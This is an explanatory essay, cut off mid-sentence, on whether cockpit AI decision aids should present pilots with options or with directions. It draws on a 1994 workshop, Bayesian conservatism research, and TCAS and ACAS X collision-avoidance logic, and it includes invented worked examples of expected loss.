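# Whether aircraft AI should give pilots options or directions

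## The question and the terms needed to follow it

An electronic crew member is an AI system on an aircraft that does some of the assessing, planning or advising that a human crew member would otherwise do. It might work out which airports the aircraft can still reach after an engine failure, or which route keeps a fighter clear of missile sites. Its designers must choose how it presents the result to the pilot. It can give several courses of action, perhaps with the odds of each, or it can tell the pilot what to do.

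Jerry Seaman put that choice to a workshop in Cambridge, England, in September 1994, in six words: "Should EC provide options or directions?" EC was the workshop's shorthand for the electronic crew member. The meeting was the third in a series that began in 1988 with British and US air force sponsorship, and the organisers limited it to sixty invited people. Taylor and Reising (1995), in *The Human-Electronic Crew*, the proceedings they edited, describe the procedure. After 27 papers the organisers split pilots, cockpit designers and AI specialists into six mixed groups, and they invited each participant to adopt one open issue and argue it through with the others. Seaman adopted this one and took it to Group 6. (The proceedings have "Seaman" at the head of a paper and "Seeman" in the list of the group's members.)

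Group 6 had five members and was led by Peter Raeth of the US Air Force's Wright Laboratory. It gave the question medium priority, below certifying such systems for flight and combat and below getting urgent information to the pilot in time. The question ranks 34th of 41 in the final table. The rank means little, since Taylor and Reising remark that the groups tended to give high ratings and that some ratings reflected the interests of influential individuals.

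### What Group 6 reported

The group's report on the question is a single paragraph and gives no answer. Its structure follows a form the organisers gave every group, which had headings for implications, influencing factors, related issues, relevant knowledge and future work.

Under implications, the group listed generating probabilistic calculations and providing "directional displays" in the cockpit. It did not explain how these relate to options and directions, but the reasoning is probably that options are hard to compare unless the system attaches a likelihood to each, and that a direction needs a display that can show one action clearly.

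Three of the influencing factors concern the machine's inputs: which data sources the aircraft has, whether the data are valid, and whether crucial data are available. The other two are how much risk the operator (the workshop's word for the pilot or other user) will accept and how risk changes during the mission.

The group also listed two related issues, the need to give the operator explanations and a "debate about data or information provision". The second makes sense only with the definitions Seaman and Thomas Metzler used in their own workshop paper. For them, data are raw material, such as the location and status of a surface-to-air missile site. Information is processed data, and it includes guidance for action, such as the safest flight path past that site, the attitude that makes the aircraft hardest to detect, and the countermeasures to use. A pilot who receives "information" in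 this sense has received something close to a direction, so the debate was largely Seaman's question in different terms.

The group identified two kinds of relevant knowledge. The first was "soft computing", a family of methods, including fuzzy logic, that work with degrees of truth or likelihood. The second was hybrids that join such methods to ordinary yes-or-no programs. The group thought future work should find out how to combine these systems so that their outputs are useful, and should develop effective display formats.

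A fuller version of the question was already on the organisers' list as issue 32. It concerned how to present a decision to the operator once the system has reached one, and it named three forms:

- decision data with an associated probability
- a conclusion with directions for action
- the computer carrying out the decision itself

Seaman's wording covers the first two and omits the third. This may be because Group 6 took it as generally accepted that the pilot would be in control, an assumption that Taylor and Reising single out in the group's work. A computer that carries out its own decisions is hard to reconcile with that assumption. Other issues on the list relate indirectly to the same problem: how to inform the pilot about risk (issue 14), what advice the system should withhold in a given situation (issue 15), and how to manage uncertainty effectively (issue 24).

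The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) now classifies AI applications in a way that resembles issue 32 but does not match it. Its levels are Level 1 (assistance to humans), Level 2 (cooperation and collaboration between human and AI) and Level 3 (advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent). Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* explains that Level 1B covers cognitive assistance to humans in decision-making. A list of options and a single direction would both seem to fall under Level 1B, because the pilot still decides and acts in both cases. A designer who places a system at that level therefore still has to answer Seaman's question.

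### The electronic crew member

The term and "black box back seater" both came into use in the 1980s, when cockpit designers began to ask whether software could do some of the work of the second person in a two-seat fighter. In Wright Laboratory's *The Human-Electronic Crew* (1992), the proceedings of the 1990 workshop, Terry Emerson and John Reising wrote that such a system might eventually replace a human crew member. *The Crew Assistant Military Aircraft CAMA* (2000), on a German system, describes the ideal as a machine with human-like cognitive capabilities but without the human deficiencies.

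Three programmes did much of the early work. The US Pilot's Associate, which dates from 1985, was meant for single-seat fighters. France's Copilote Electronique was also for combat aircraft, while Germany's CASSY was a cockpit assistant for civil flying that reached flight test. All three kept the pilot in charge but divided the work differently. Wright Laboratory records that a British Tornado pilot who arrived at the 1990 workshop as a sceptic left seeing real value in the idea, persuaded by the undramatic example of guidance home after a strike when he was low on fuel.

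### One flight, with numbers

For example, an airliner is an hour from its destination, where morning fog may close the runway. The captain can continue as planned, hold near the airport for thirty minutes while the fog thins, or divert now to another airport. An electronic crew member that presents all three choices is giving *options*, while one that presents only "divert now" is giving a *direction*.

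A *status display* shows the situation and leaves the response to the pilot. Here it might show the visibility on the runway, the age of the weather report and the fuel remaining. A *command display* shows the response itself, for example "climb" or "reduce flaps". *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* used these terms for an experiment on icing, in which nine pilots flew simulated approaches with a status display, nine with a command display and nine with neither. A command display always gives a direction, whereas a status display contains no courses of action and so gives neither options nor a direction.

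Suppose now that the system puts the *probability* of a closed runway at 0.2 if the aircraft continues and at 0.1 if it holds first. That is a *probabilistic output*, a likelihood where a simpler system would have given one certain answer, such as "runway open on arrival". To compare the three courses the system also needs to know how bad each outcome would be. *Expected loss* combines the two. For one course of action, it is the probability of each bad outcome multiplied by how bad that outcome is, added up:

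expected loss = p₁ × loss₁ + p₂ × loss₂ + …

The figures below are invented and use an arbitrary scale. Reaching a closed runway is worse after holding, because the aircraft then has to divert with less fuel.

| Course of action | Certain loss from delay | Probability of a closed runway | Further loss if the runway is closed | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 0.2 | 50 | 0.2 × 50 = 10 |
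| Hold for thirty minutes | 4 | 0.1 | 80 | 4 + 0.1 × 80 = 12 |
| Divert now | 15 | none | none | 15 |

Continuing has the lowest expected loss, slightly below holding. How much the captain should rely on this ranking depends first on *calibration*, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated system gives a probability of 0.2 that fog will close the runway, fog closes it about one time in five. Suppose fog actually closes the runway twice as often as the system predicts, for both continuing and holding. The expected losses become 20 for continuing, 20 for holding and 15 for diverting, so diverting goes from the worst option to the best. No single flight would reveal the fault, because a closed runway is consistent with a probability of 0.2.

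*Data validity* means that the inputs are correct, current and complete enough to support the conclusion drawn from them. A weather report may be two hours old, or the other airport may have closed since the last update. The system can still do the arithmetic correctly with bad inputs, and the screen would show 10, 12 and 15 just as it would with good ones.

The losses in the table are human judgements rather than sensor readings. Somebody had to judge that reaching a closed runway after flying straight there is a little over three times as bad as diverting at once. That judgement expresses *risk acceptance*, how much chance of harm a person or organisation will take for a given gain. A more cautious airline might double the two losses, to 100 and 160. The results would then be 20, 20 and 15, the same as when the probabilities were wrong by a factor of two. A captain who sees only the word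 "continue" cannot tell how cautious the judgement behind it was, or how small a change in the probabilities or losses would have reversed the recommendation.

The numbers also change during the flight. As the aircraft burns fuel, a closed runway becomes more serious and the other airport may drop out of reach. *Mission risk* is the danger to aircraft, crew and task at a given point in the flight. Because it changes, a ranking that is right an hour from the destination may be wrong twenty minutes from it. Mission risk can change more on a military sortie because enemy action also affects the danger.

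### Between options and a direction

Many systems would combine a list of options with a recommendation. The display in the fog example could show all three courses in order of expected loss, with "continue" highlighted at the top. These are formally options, since the captain can still pick any of them, but a captain with no time to read past the highlighted line will probably treat it as a direction. *Automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it against other evidence, makes this more likely. Whether the list works more like options or a direction depends on what else the captain can see (such as the narrow gap between 10 and 12) and how much effort it takes to choose the second entry.

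The literature on automation treats these differences as levels on a scale. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offered a framework for deciding which functions to automate and to what extent. On its ten-level scale, a computer that offers a complete set of alternatives is one level below a computer that narrows them to a few, and two levels below one that suggests a single alternative. The highlighted list falls between the last two levels. CASSY's planning module did something similar, presenting one or several flight plans as proposals that the crew could accept or modify. A single plan that the crew can modify is weaker than a direction, even though it shows them only one course.

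People who have worked on the question hold roughly four positions. Some favour directions, among them Seaman and Metzler, who thought that human decision-makers are slow with large amounts of data and too reluctant to accept risk. The aircrew at Cambridge leaned towards options, asking for aids that give them information relevant to their own decision criteria. A third group would have the system recommend nothing and help the pilot reason, for instance by shading on a map the area that the remaining fuel can reach. Others would vary the form of the advice with the situation, giving options in the cruise and a direction when only seconds remain. These groups disagree about how much a display can convey in the time available. A captain an hour from a foggy airport can study three courses of action and the odds of each, while a fighter pilot with a missile closing may have time to read one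 word. They also disagree about how good the machine's data and stated confidence are, and about whether the pilot, the airline or the commander should decide how much risk to accept.

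## The case for directions

Seaman had largely answered his own question before he took it to Group 6. He and Metzler had argued earlier in the workshop, in a paper included in Taylor and Reising's proceedings, that machines should turn battlefield data into guidance for action. Seaman worked for McDonnell Douglas Helicopter Systems and Metzler for the US Army's Aviation and Troop Command. They wrote with helicopter and tank crews in mind, but thought the same reasoning applied to commanders well behind the front.

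### From data to directions

Seaman and Metzler began with their distinction between raw data and information that guides action. Military programmes of the early 1990s concentrated on data, aiming to give everyone on the battlefield the same accurate and timely picture. Seaman and Metzler expected these programmes to make progress, but objected that a better picture does not improve the quality or speed of the conclusions people draw from it. For example, a pilot who can see every missile site still has to work out a route.

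Seaman and Metzler blamed two human weaknesses for errors at this stage. One is selective perception, in which people notice data that fit their expectations and habits and miss the rest. Time pressure further reduces what they take in. The other is "predictive conservatism", a tendency to draw weaker conclusions than the evidence supports. The term describes what people believe, not how cautiously they act.

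From this, Seaman and Metzler derived a rule for dividing the work. The machine should be considered first for any task that involves interpreting large quantities of data, finding a pattern in them, predicting events and turning the prediction into guidance. Humans are candidates for whatever remains. Seaman and Metzler knew that other people in the field started with the human, and wrote, "We disagree with the others." They also reversed the usual burden of proof, arguing that the machine should keep these tasks until somebody convincingly shows that its predicted chances of success are unrealistic. They added that reluctance to start with the machine may itself be a sign of the human difficulty in accepting risk.

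By 1994 it was becoming accepted practice to require the pilot's agreement for anything in the cockpit that called for human judgement. Seaman and Metzler attributed this to a lack of confidence in new technology. They compared it with earlier hesitation over multi-function displays, the screens that replaced dials, and expected the reluctance to pass. Where they described a machine explaining its predictions to a commander, they asked in brackets whether the explanation would be necessary.

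A machine that gives directions can still account for uncertainty. Seaman and Metzler wanted it to treat data as probabilistic, because forcing an uncertain report into a yes or a no introduces an error that nobody can quantify. The machine can use probabilities throughout its calculation and show the pilot only the resulting direction. Whether the machine should reason with probabilities and whether the pilot should see them are separate design decisions, though they are easy to confuse.

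The argument has gaps, some of which they acknowledged. They assumed that sensors, communications and data checking all worked properly, which sets aside the problem of data validity that Group 6 later listed. They also saw that nobody had yet used such systems in combat, so there were no experts whose knowledge a programmer could write down. Their answer was to try ideas out in laboratories and simulators.

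### Edwards and the poker chips

The evidence for predictive conservatism came from Ward Edwards, a psychologist at the University of Michigan who studied the problem for the US Air Force in the 1960s. The standard example uses two bags of poker chips, one with 70% red chips and 30% blue, the other with 30% red and 70% blue. An experimenter picks a bag by tossing a coin, then draws twelve chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. The experimenter then asks how likely it is that the chips came from the mainly red bag.

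Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives an exact answer. Each red chip is 7/3 times as likely to come from the mainly red bag as from the other, and each blue chip is 3/7 times as likely. These figures are *likelihood ratios*. The coin toss makes the starting odds even, and each chip multiplies them by its ratio:

odds = 1 × (7/3)⁸ × (3/7)⁴ = (7/3)⁴ ≈ 29.6

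Odds of 29.6 to 1 equal a probability of about 0.97. The ratios for the four blue chips cancel those for four of the eight red chips, so only the surplus of four red chips affects the answer, and five red and one blue would give the same result.

People give far lower figures. *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems* (Edwards, 1966) describes an experiment with bags of this kind in which the surplus of one colour sometimes reached 25 chips. A surplus that large justifies a probability above 0.9999, but participants answered between 0.80 and 0.90. Rewarding accuracy improved the answers over time, and asking for odds instead of probabilities also helped, but neither removed the error.

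The effect also appeared in a task closer to military work. Phillips, Hays and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in complex probabilistic inference*, showed people what they described as the output of a computerised radar, with dots that could fall in any of twelve sectors. Participants judged which of four states was producing the dots. Displays gave them every probability they needed, so they only had to do the arithmetic. Edwards reports that when the correct answer was 0.95, people answered between 0.50 and 0.75.

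Seaman and Metzler took their account from Edwards's 1968 chapter *Conservatism in human information processing*. Edwards wrote that, as a first approximation, people need two to five observations to change their opinions as much as one observation should. For the twelve chips, a surplus of four would then have the effect of a surplus of between 0.8 and two. The typical answer would lie between about 0.66 and 0.84, whereas Bayes' rule gives 0.97.

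Edwards thought the main cause was probably that people judge each piece of data accurately on its own but then fail to combine the pieces. This is the most useful part of his work for the case for directions, because a computer can easily combine many small pieces of evidence by a fixed rule.

### A machine that combines human judgements

Edwards designed a system around this finding and called it probabilistic information processing, or PIP. In PIP, a person judges each report as it arrives, estimating how much more likely it would be under one hypothesis than under another. The computer then multiplies these ratios by Bayes' rule.

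Edwards tested PIP in an imaginary version of 1975, in which 34 participants played duty operators at the Pentagon. They received reports from early-warning radar, reconnaissance satellites and intelligence sources, and had to weigh five hypotheses about an imminent war against a sixth, that peace would continue. One group used PIP, and another used a method that Edwards meant to resemble existing practice. When the PIP group's judgements gave odds of 99 to 1 for a war hypothesis over peace, the second group's odds were only about 2 to 1.

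The difference in certainty is striking, but the world of 1975 was invented, so there was no correct answer to compare with. Edwards accepted that the data could not show which groups were biased. A smaller experiment did have correct answers, and in it PIP roughly matched the best possible performance, with odds that were sometimes too extreme and sometimes not extreme enough.

Seaman and Metzler say Edwards showed that "purely mathematical" methods predict events with greater certainty than humans. Their description leaves out the people who supplied PIP's likelihood ratios. Edwards expected human judgement to be necessary wherever a situation was too unusual for anyone to have counted frequencies, which he thought would be common in military command. His results support dividing the work between people and computers more clearly than they support handing over the whole task. They also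 support Bayes' rule specifically, whereas Seaman and Metzler put fuzzy logic first, although they thought it might need to be combined with Bayesian calculation.

Even so, Edwards proposed something close to directions. He broke decision-making into thirteen steps and assigned each to people, machines or both. People would recognise the problem, list the available actions and judge the value of each outcome, all ahead of time. When the decision came, people would judge the individual reports, and the machine would combine them and choose the action with the highest expected value, which is equivalent to the lowest expected loss. Edwards even suggested that people should not be allowed to combine probabilities with payoffs if a machine could do it, because people in gambling experiments had favourite probabilities and paid too much to bet at them. A commander would still supervise PIP and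 could overrule its assessment, though Edwards hoped this would seldom happen.

### How far the finding reaches

Later experimenters repeated the basic result many times. Fischer, Edwards and Kelly (1978), in *Decision Theoretic Aids for Inference, Evaluation, and Decision Making*, reviewed some fifteen years of this research and concluded that unaided human judgement in complex tasks is highly fallible. Formal models typically did better. The dispute is over how much the laboratory tasks resemble real ones.

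Winkler and Murphy, in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results*, suggested that conservatism might be an artefact of the laboratory. This is plausible because the simple form of Bayes' rule assumes that all the data are reliable, that the situation doesn't change while they come in, and that the items are independent of one another once the true hypothesis is fixed. Poker chips meet all of these conditions, but battlefield reports may meet none of them.

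Suppose two reports of a missile site each have a likelihood ratio of 7/3, and the odds start even. If the reports are independent, the probability of a site is 0.84. If the second merely repeats the first, it is 0.70. A pilot who has learned to discount second reports will therefore look conservative in a laboratory test when the reports are independent, but may be about right in flight. A machine can also allow for the overlap, but only if someone specifies which reports share a source.

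Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found that conservatism decreased as each item of data became less informative. If that holds outside the laboratory, people may do better than the chip experiments suggest when they have many weak clues. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found in 1973 that people can also make the opposite error, giving too little weight to the prior probability, in which case vivid new evidence moves them too far.

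Seaman and Metzler cared most about whether decisions would improve, and the evidence on this was thin. Fischer and colleagues wrote that nobody could say whether, or by how much, decision aids had improved actual decisions. Busy commands could not be run as controlled experiments, important decisions rarely repeated themselves, and a good decision could still turn out badly. Much of the supporting evidence was anecdotal or came from laboratories. The research gives good reason to let a machine combine information when the probabilities are known and the overlaps between sources are understood, but much less reason otherwise.

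### Cautious estimates and cautious decisions

Seaman and Metzler also wrote that a machine free of predictive conservatism would make more accurate predictions, and they equated this with a "higher willingness to accept risk". This is a mistake, because how likely a pilot thinks a danger is and how much danger the pilot will accept are separate matters.

Edwards's figures show that conservatism pulls people's probability estimates towards the middle. When the correct probability is 0.95, people say between 0.50 and 0.75, and when it is 0.01, they may say 0.15. People therefore overestimate the risk of unlikely dangers and underestimate the risk of likely ones.

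Suppose a pilot must decide whether to fly on past a possible missile site. On an arbitrary scale, meeting an active site is a loss of 100 and turning back is a loss of 10. If the evidence supports a probability of 0.01 that the site is active, flying on has an expected loss of 1 and is the better choice. A pilot who puts the probability at 0.15 expects a loss of 15 from flying on, and so turns back. In this case conservatism does produce excessive caution, as Seaman and Metzler feared.

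Now suppose troops on the ground are depending on the aircraft, so turning back means a loss of 80, and the evidence supports a probability of 0.95. Flying on has an expected loss of 95, so the pilot should turn back. A pilot who estimates the probability at 0.70 expects a loss of 70 and flies on. Here the same bias makes the pilot too bold, and a machine without the bias would accept less risk than the human.

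Even correct probabilities would not be enough to decide how much risk to take. As with the captain in the fog, that decision also depends on how bad the possible losses would be, and whose values should determine that is a further question.

The case for directions does not need this step. Edwards argues only that people should set the values in advance and that a machine should then combine and choose, because it does both more consistently. How bold or timid the directions are depends on those values. Collision avoidance is the part of aviation where engineers have built something very close to this, and pilots follow the directions it gives.

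### Directions that pilots already follow

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) warns a crew about nearby aircraft and, if a collision threatens, tells them how to avoid it. Congress required TCAS in the United States after a series of mid-air collisions. One over the Grand Canyon in 1956 killed 128 people and led to the creation of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Better radar control and airspace design made flying safer, but collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986 killed 144 and 82 people. All large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide must now carry TCAS.

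*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains how TCAS works. TCAS sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to estimate their distance, bearing and altitude. It extends both flight paths in straight lines to find how soon the aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will then be. If both the time and the distance are small, it compares a standard climb with a standard descent, assuming the pilot will respond after five seconds. It selects whichever gives more separation, then chooses the gentlest rate of climb or descent that keeps the aircraft far enough apart.

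The crew usually gets a warning first. A voice announces "Traffic, Traffic" and a screen highlights the other aircraft, so this stage is a status display. If the threat continues, the voice says something like "Climb, Climb", and the vertical speed indicator shows the rates to fly in green and the rates to avoid in red. This is officially called a *resolution advisory*, but it is a direction because it gives the pilot only one manoeuvre, which is always vertical.

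*The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) puts the risk for jet transports at about one mid-air collision in every 100 million flight hours. The rate had fallen to roughly a tenth of its 1970 level, while annual flight hours had more than quadrupled. TCAS was not the only cause, because air traffic surveillance also improved over the period. But according to Lincoln Laboratory's summary of the article, TCAS, by then on more than 25,000 aircraft, had prevented several catastrophic accidents. This is much stronger evidence than anyone had for the decision aids of the 1970s.

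### How ACAS X arrives at a direction

TCAS selects its advisories with a large, complicated set of rules, many of which compensate for sensor errors and unexpected pilot responses. Its designated successor, Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), replaces the rules with a table of numbers that a computer calculates in advance. The mathematical approach dates from 2010, when Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues presented it to the FAA in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, a few years before the programme's first flight tests.

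In flight, ACAS X first estimates where the aircraft are, using new sensor measurements that arrive every second. Because these measurements are all slightly wrong, it keeps a range of possible *states*, each with a probability, rather than one position and speed for each aircraft. A state consists of the positions and velocities of both aircraft, and describing the problem adequately may take as many as 10 million states.

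A second set of probabilities describes how each state may change. If the pilot receives a direction to climb, the aircraft will probably be somewhat higher at the next step, but it may be much higher or may not have climbed. The model also covers pilots, assigning some probability to a wide range of delays in their response.

The designers then assign penalties to possible events. A near mid-air collision carries a very large penalty. Issuing an advisory carries a small one, with further penalties for reversing it from climb to descend (or vice versa) and for demanding a steeper rate. Without these smaller penalties, the system would issue an advisory whenever doing so reduced the risk at all.

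A method called *dynamic programming* turns the probabilities and costs into a table. The computer starts at the moment of possible collision, where it knows the cost of every state, and works backwards one step at a time. For each earlier state it calculates

cost of an action = immediate cost + average cost of the states that may follow

where the average gives more weight to the likelier states. The computer records the action with the lowest total, and that total becomes the cost of the state for the next step back. In symbols, if J(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s, c(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ comes next, then

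J(s) = minₐ [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′) ]

There are more possible paths through the states than particles in the universe, but working backwards avoids having to list them. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that the whole calculation took about ten minutes on one thread of a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes.

On board, ACAS X only has to look up entries in the table. Every second, it uses the probabilities of the current states to find the right ones and identifies the action with the lowest expected cost. MGHPCC, a computing centre in Massachusetts, describes the outcome as "a single best action". The pilot hears the advisory and sees the vertical rate to fly, but is not shown the probabilities or costs.

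### A worked choice

In a simplified example with invented figures, suppose a near-collision carries a penalty of 1 and an alert a penalty of 0.01, and the system's only choices are to give no alert or to direct the pilot to climb.

| Encounter | Action | Risk of near-collision | Cost of alert | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | No alert | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| First | Climb | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
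| Second | No alert | 0.005 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Second | Climb | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.011 |

In the first encounter the system directs a climb. In the second it issues no alert, although a climb would again cut the risk to a fifth. With these costs, an alert is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by more than 0.01 in absolute terms, and in the second encounter it would lower it by only 0.004.

The same rule can also lead the system not to alert when the danger is extreme. If a collision is so close that a climb would reduce the risk only from 0.9 to 0.895, giving no alert has the lower expected loss. Kochenderfer and colleagues show this in a simplified version of ACAS X in which every pilot takes exactly five seconds to respond. It gives no alert when less than five seconds remain, because the pilot could not respond in time. The real system allows for pilots who respond faster, so later alerts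 can be worthwhile.

Their simplified version also behaves in two ways that a pilot might not expect. When both aircraft are level and at nearly the same altitude, it sometimes waits before giving a direction. A short delay can show which aircraft will end up higher, so that the system doesn't give a direction it would later have to reverse. An aircraft climbing from just below another may also be told to keep climbing, because it no longer has time to level off and pass underneath. A pilot could work this out, but probably not in the time available.

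In simulations, the full system reduced the risk of collision by 47% and the number of alerts by 40% compared with TCAS. The drop in alerts matters because most TCAS advisories occur during normal, safe flying. In one common case, where two aircraft deliberately pass 500 feet apart, alerts fell from 42,079 to 18,598. However, ACAS X issued 2,783 more advisories than TCAS for aircraft approaching parallel runways, because the designers had not modelled these approaches explicitly.

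The designers of ACAS X also adjusted it to suit pilots. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) treats suitability and acceptability as aims alongside safety. It gives particular attention to reversals, since a pilot who hears "descend" and then "climb" may become confused or stop trusting the system. In one recorded encounter, TCAS directed a descent through the other aircraft's altitude, reversed to a climb, and then weakened the climb. ACAS X resolved the same encounter by telling the pilot not to descend, which the crew probably did not intend to do anyway.

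### Überlingen

On 1 July 2002 two aircraft with working TCAS units collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. TCAS had directed one crew to climb and the other to descend, which would have kept the aircraft apart. But an air traffic controller had told the first crew to descend, and they followed the controller while the second crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

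The accident is better evidence against giving a crew two conflicting directions than against directions in general, even though one crew obeyed theirs and died. The other crew received an instruction to climb from a machine and an instruction to descend from a person, and had seconds to decide which to follow. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets standards for air transport, later made explicit that a pilot who receives a resolution advisory must follow it even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless the manoeuvre would itself endanger the aircraft.

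TCAS also had a flaw. Kochenderfer and colleagues note that it could have prevented the collision by detecting that one crew was not complying and directing the other to climb instead of descend. Its logic did not allow this. Engineers later modified it to handle that situation, but the underlying difficulty was that TCAS was designed on the assumption that pilots would follow its directions. Radar recordings show that they do not always respond as assumed.

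Whether a direction is worth giving depends partly on how often pilots comply. In the first encounter in the table, a climb reduced the risk from 0.05 to 0.01. If only half of pilots climb and the rest carry on as before, the average risk after the alert is 0.03. Adding 0.01 for the disturbance the alert causes gives an expected loss of 0.04, which is still better than the 0.05 for silence, but most of the advantage is gone. If fewer than a quarter of pilots complied, silence would be better. A pilot who does the opposite of the advisory, as happened at Überlingen, may be in more danger than one who ignores it. Unnecessary alerts therefore do harm beyond the disturbance they cause if they teach crews to hesitate over necessary ones.

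### Why directions suit collision avoidance

The most obvious reason to give directions is time. The simplified ACAS X plots cover only the last 40 seconds before a possible collision, and TCAS allows the pilot five seconds to react. A pilot who spent another ten seconds comparing the probabilities of a climb and a descent would lose much of the benefit of either maneuver. Most of the uses Seaman and Metzler had in mind allowed more time. They wanted machines to recommend flight routes, observation positions and plans of attack, and a crew might have minutes to consider some of these.

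Collision avoidance also involves two crews who cannot easily talk to each other, and the right action for one depends on what the other does. If each crew chose at random between climbing and descending, they would go the same way half the time. TCAS units prevent this by exchanging messages. A unit that selects a climb sends the other aircraft an instruction not to climb, and if both select the same direction at once, the aircraft with the higher identification number has to reverse. Giving crews options would undo this coordination unless each crew's choice immediately restricted the other's. This argument for directions holds even if both pilots are perfectly rational, because they would still need a way to determine which of them climbs.

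It also helps that both crews, the airlines and the controller all want to avoid a collision, and that no gain could justify one. The designers still had to decide how many unnecessary alerts to tolerate, but they were weighing a nuisance against a disaster. A strike pilot choosing a route must weigh the target, the fuel, the crew's survival and perhaps the safety of other aircraft, and reasonable people rank these differently. Edwards's scheme requires someone to reduce these to a single number in advance, and he admitted that this was the hardest practical part of choosing an action.

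Finally, designers of collision avoidance systems have many encounters to test against. The developers of ACAS X ran its logic through more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert, and simulated situations too rare to appear in the recordings. MGHPCC's *ACAS X* reports billions of hours of virtual flight since then, for a family of systems that now includes versions for airliners, helicopters and drones. The developers looked for errors themselves and had completed six rounds of testing and adjustment before the prototype's first planned flight, whereas Seaman and Metzler would have given the machine its tasks first and waited for someone to prove its probabilities unrealistic.

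## The case for options

The aircrew at the Cambridge workshop wanted a different kind of help from the one Seaman and Metzler proposed. According to Taylor and Reising, their main point was that a decision aid should offer information related to the criteria a crew already uses to decide. They did not want a secondary role as "tag along button pushers". They did not object to an electronic crew member, provided that it never surprised them and they stayed in charge. But Taylor and Reising thought pilots would probably need more help than this, because missions were becoming so complex and crews so small.

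The aircrew would get what they wanted from a list of options that described each by the fuel left on arrival or the exposure to missile sites, but not from the single word "divert". They were not quite asking for options, though, because a system could show that information without listing any courses of action.

### Why a pilot might want more than one answer

Group Captain G. A. Miller of the Royal Air Force opened the workshop by arguing broadly for keeping decisions with the pilot. He said that a human can surprise the enemy by seizing an unexpected opportunity with a course of action that a computer might classify as illogical. His claim rested on what computers could do in 1994, and it has weakened as they have improved. The other arguments for options would hold even if the computer were very clever.

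One is that the pilot usually has some information that the machine lacks. In the earlier fog example, the system gave expected losses of 10 for continuing, 12 for holding and 15 for diverting. Suppose a passenger falls ill and nobody has told the system. The captain judges that the delay in reaching a hospital adds a loss of 10 if the flight continues and 15 if it holds, while the other airport is close enough to add nothing. The totals become 20, 27 and 15, so the captain should divert. A captain who has the full list can make this correction by simple addition. A captain who has received only "continue" knows that something has changed, but not whether it is enough to reverse the advice. (It is enough if it makes continuing worse by more than 5, compared with diverting.)

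Pilots' responsibility for the outcome is another reason to give them options. A pilot who has to answer for the outcome needs some basis for overriding a machine, and seeing the alternatives it rejected provides part of that basis. When Miller commanded a Tornado squadron, he let crews fly low through bad weather on terrain-following radar because the pilot could monitor the system and override it. He would not have trusted the electronics alone. The argument has limits because regulators can change what pilots answer for. For example, they require pilots to follow a TCAS advisory, so a pilot who obeys one does not have to justify climbing instead of descending.

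A crew with a second plan ready loses less time when the first one fails. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the US Air Force team developing its Advanced Battle Management System, gives the example of a bomber that could attack from several directions. Each approach has its own risks and needs different support, such as refuelling or the suppression of air defences. Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that Ohlund wants machines to explore many courses of action so that "options remain open as the situation develops".

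When a direction fails, even a fast machine can issue a good new one only if a second plan is still possible. For example, a tanker must already be in position, or an airliner must have enough fuel left to reach another airport. A pilot who knows the fallback can keep it available. A machine could also do this through the directions it gives, but only for the failures its designers have modelled.

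### Naval operators and a single best hypothesis

A. Simpson and G. N. Brander of Britain's Defence Research Agency studied what people do when a machine displays one answer and they have other information. Their paper, in Taylor and Reising's proceedings, concerns a prototype system for ships, so it applies only indirectly to cockpits. The system combined sensor reports into one picture of the vessels and aircraft around a ship. It generated several hypotheses about what it had detected but displayed only the best one.

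Simpson and Brander collected data in two trials, in June 1992 and February 1993. After the first, 50% of operators trusted the system, 25% did not and 25% were unsure. After the second, 40% trusted it, 20% did not and 40% were unsure. The groups were probably very small, since the percentages are multiples of 25 in the first trial and mostly multiples of 10 in the second. Experience made the operators more confident that they knew how accurate the system was, and 90% said they did after the second trial. But 80% were still unsure whether it was predictable, so they had a sense of how often it was wrong but could not tell when it would be.

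Software logs from the second trial show that operators tried 818 times to change the system's label for whether a contact was hostile and 648 times to change its label for the type of platform. Some operators had information that the system lacked, such as visual sightings and voice reports. Others disagreed with its rules, for example when it labelled contacts moving at 25 knots as aircraft and they thought the contacts were ships. Most operators could not say why they would change a label, beyond a "gut feeling". Simpson and Brander thought this was probably because people rely on context, including the history of the situation and how similar situations have developed.

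The totals do not include how many of the changes were correct, or how many labels the operators left alone. It is also unclear whether the operators would have used the hidden hypotheses. During the recorded periods of the second trial, nobody opened the separate window that showed the penalty points behind each judgement, a rough measure of the system's certainty. Operators also said they often consulted the system's explanations, but according to the logs they rarely did. In interviews they asked for a clearer display of certainty, preferably graphical. Simpson and Brander left open how many alternatives an operator could cope with, and in what circumstances.

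The trials therefore support the claim about the operator's extra information much more strongly than they support displaying a list. They also concern identifying a contact, whereas a pilot's options concern how to respond to it.

### Airline pilots and a poor suggestion

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, came closer to the pilot's problem. They asked 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to reroute flights around bad weather on a desktop computer. Ten pilots used each of three versions of the planning software:

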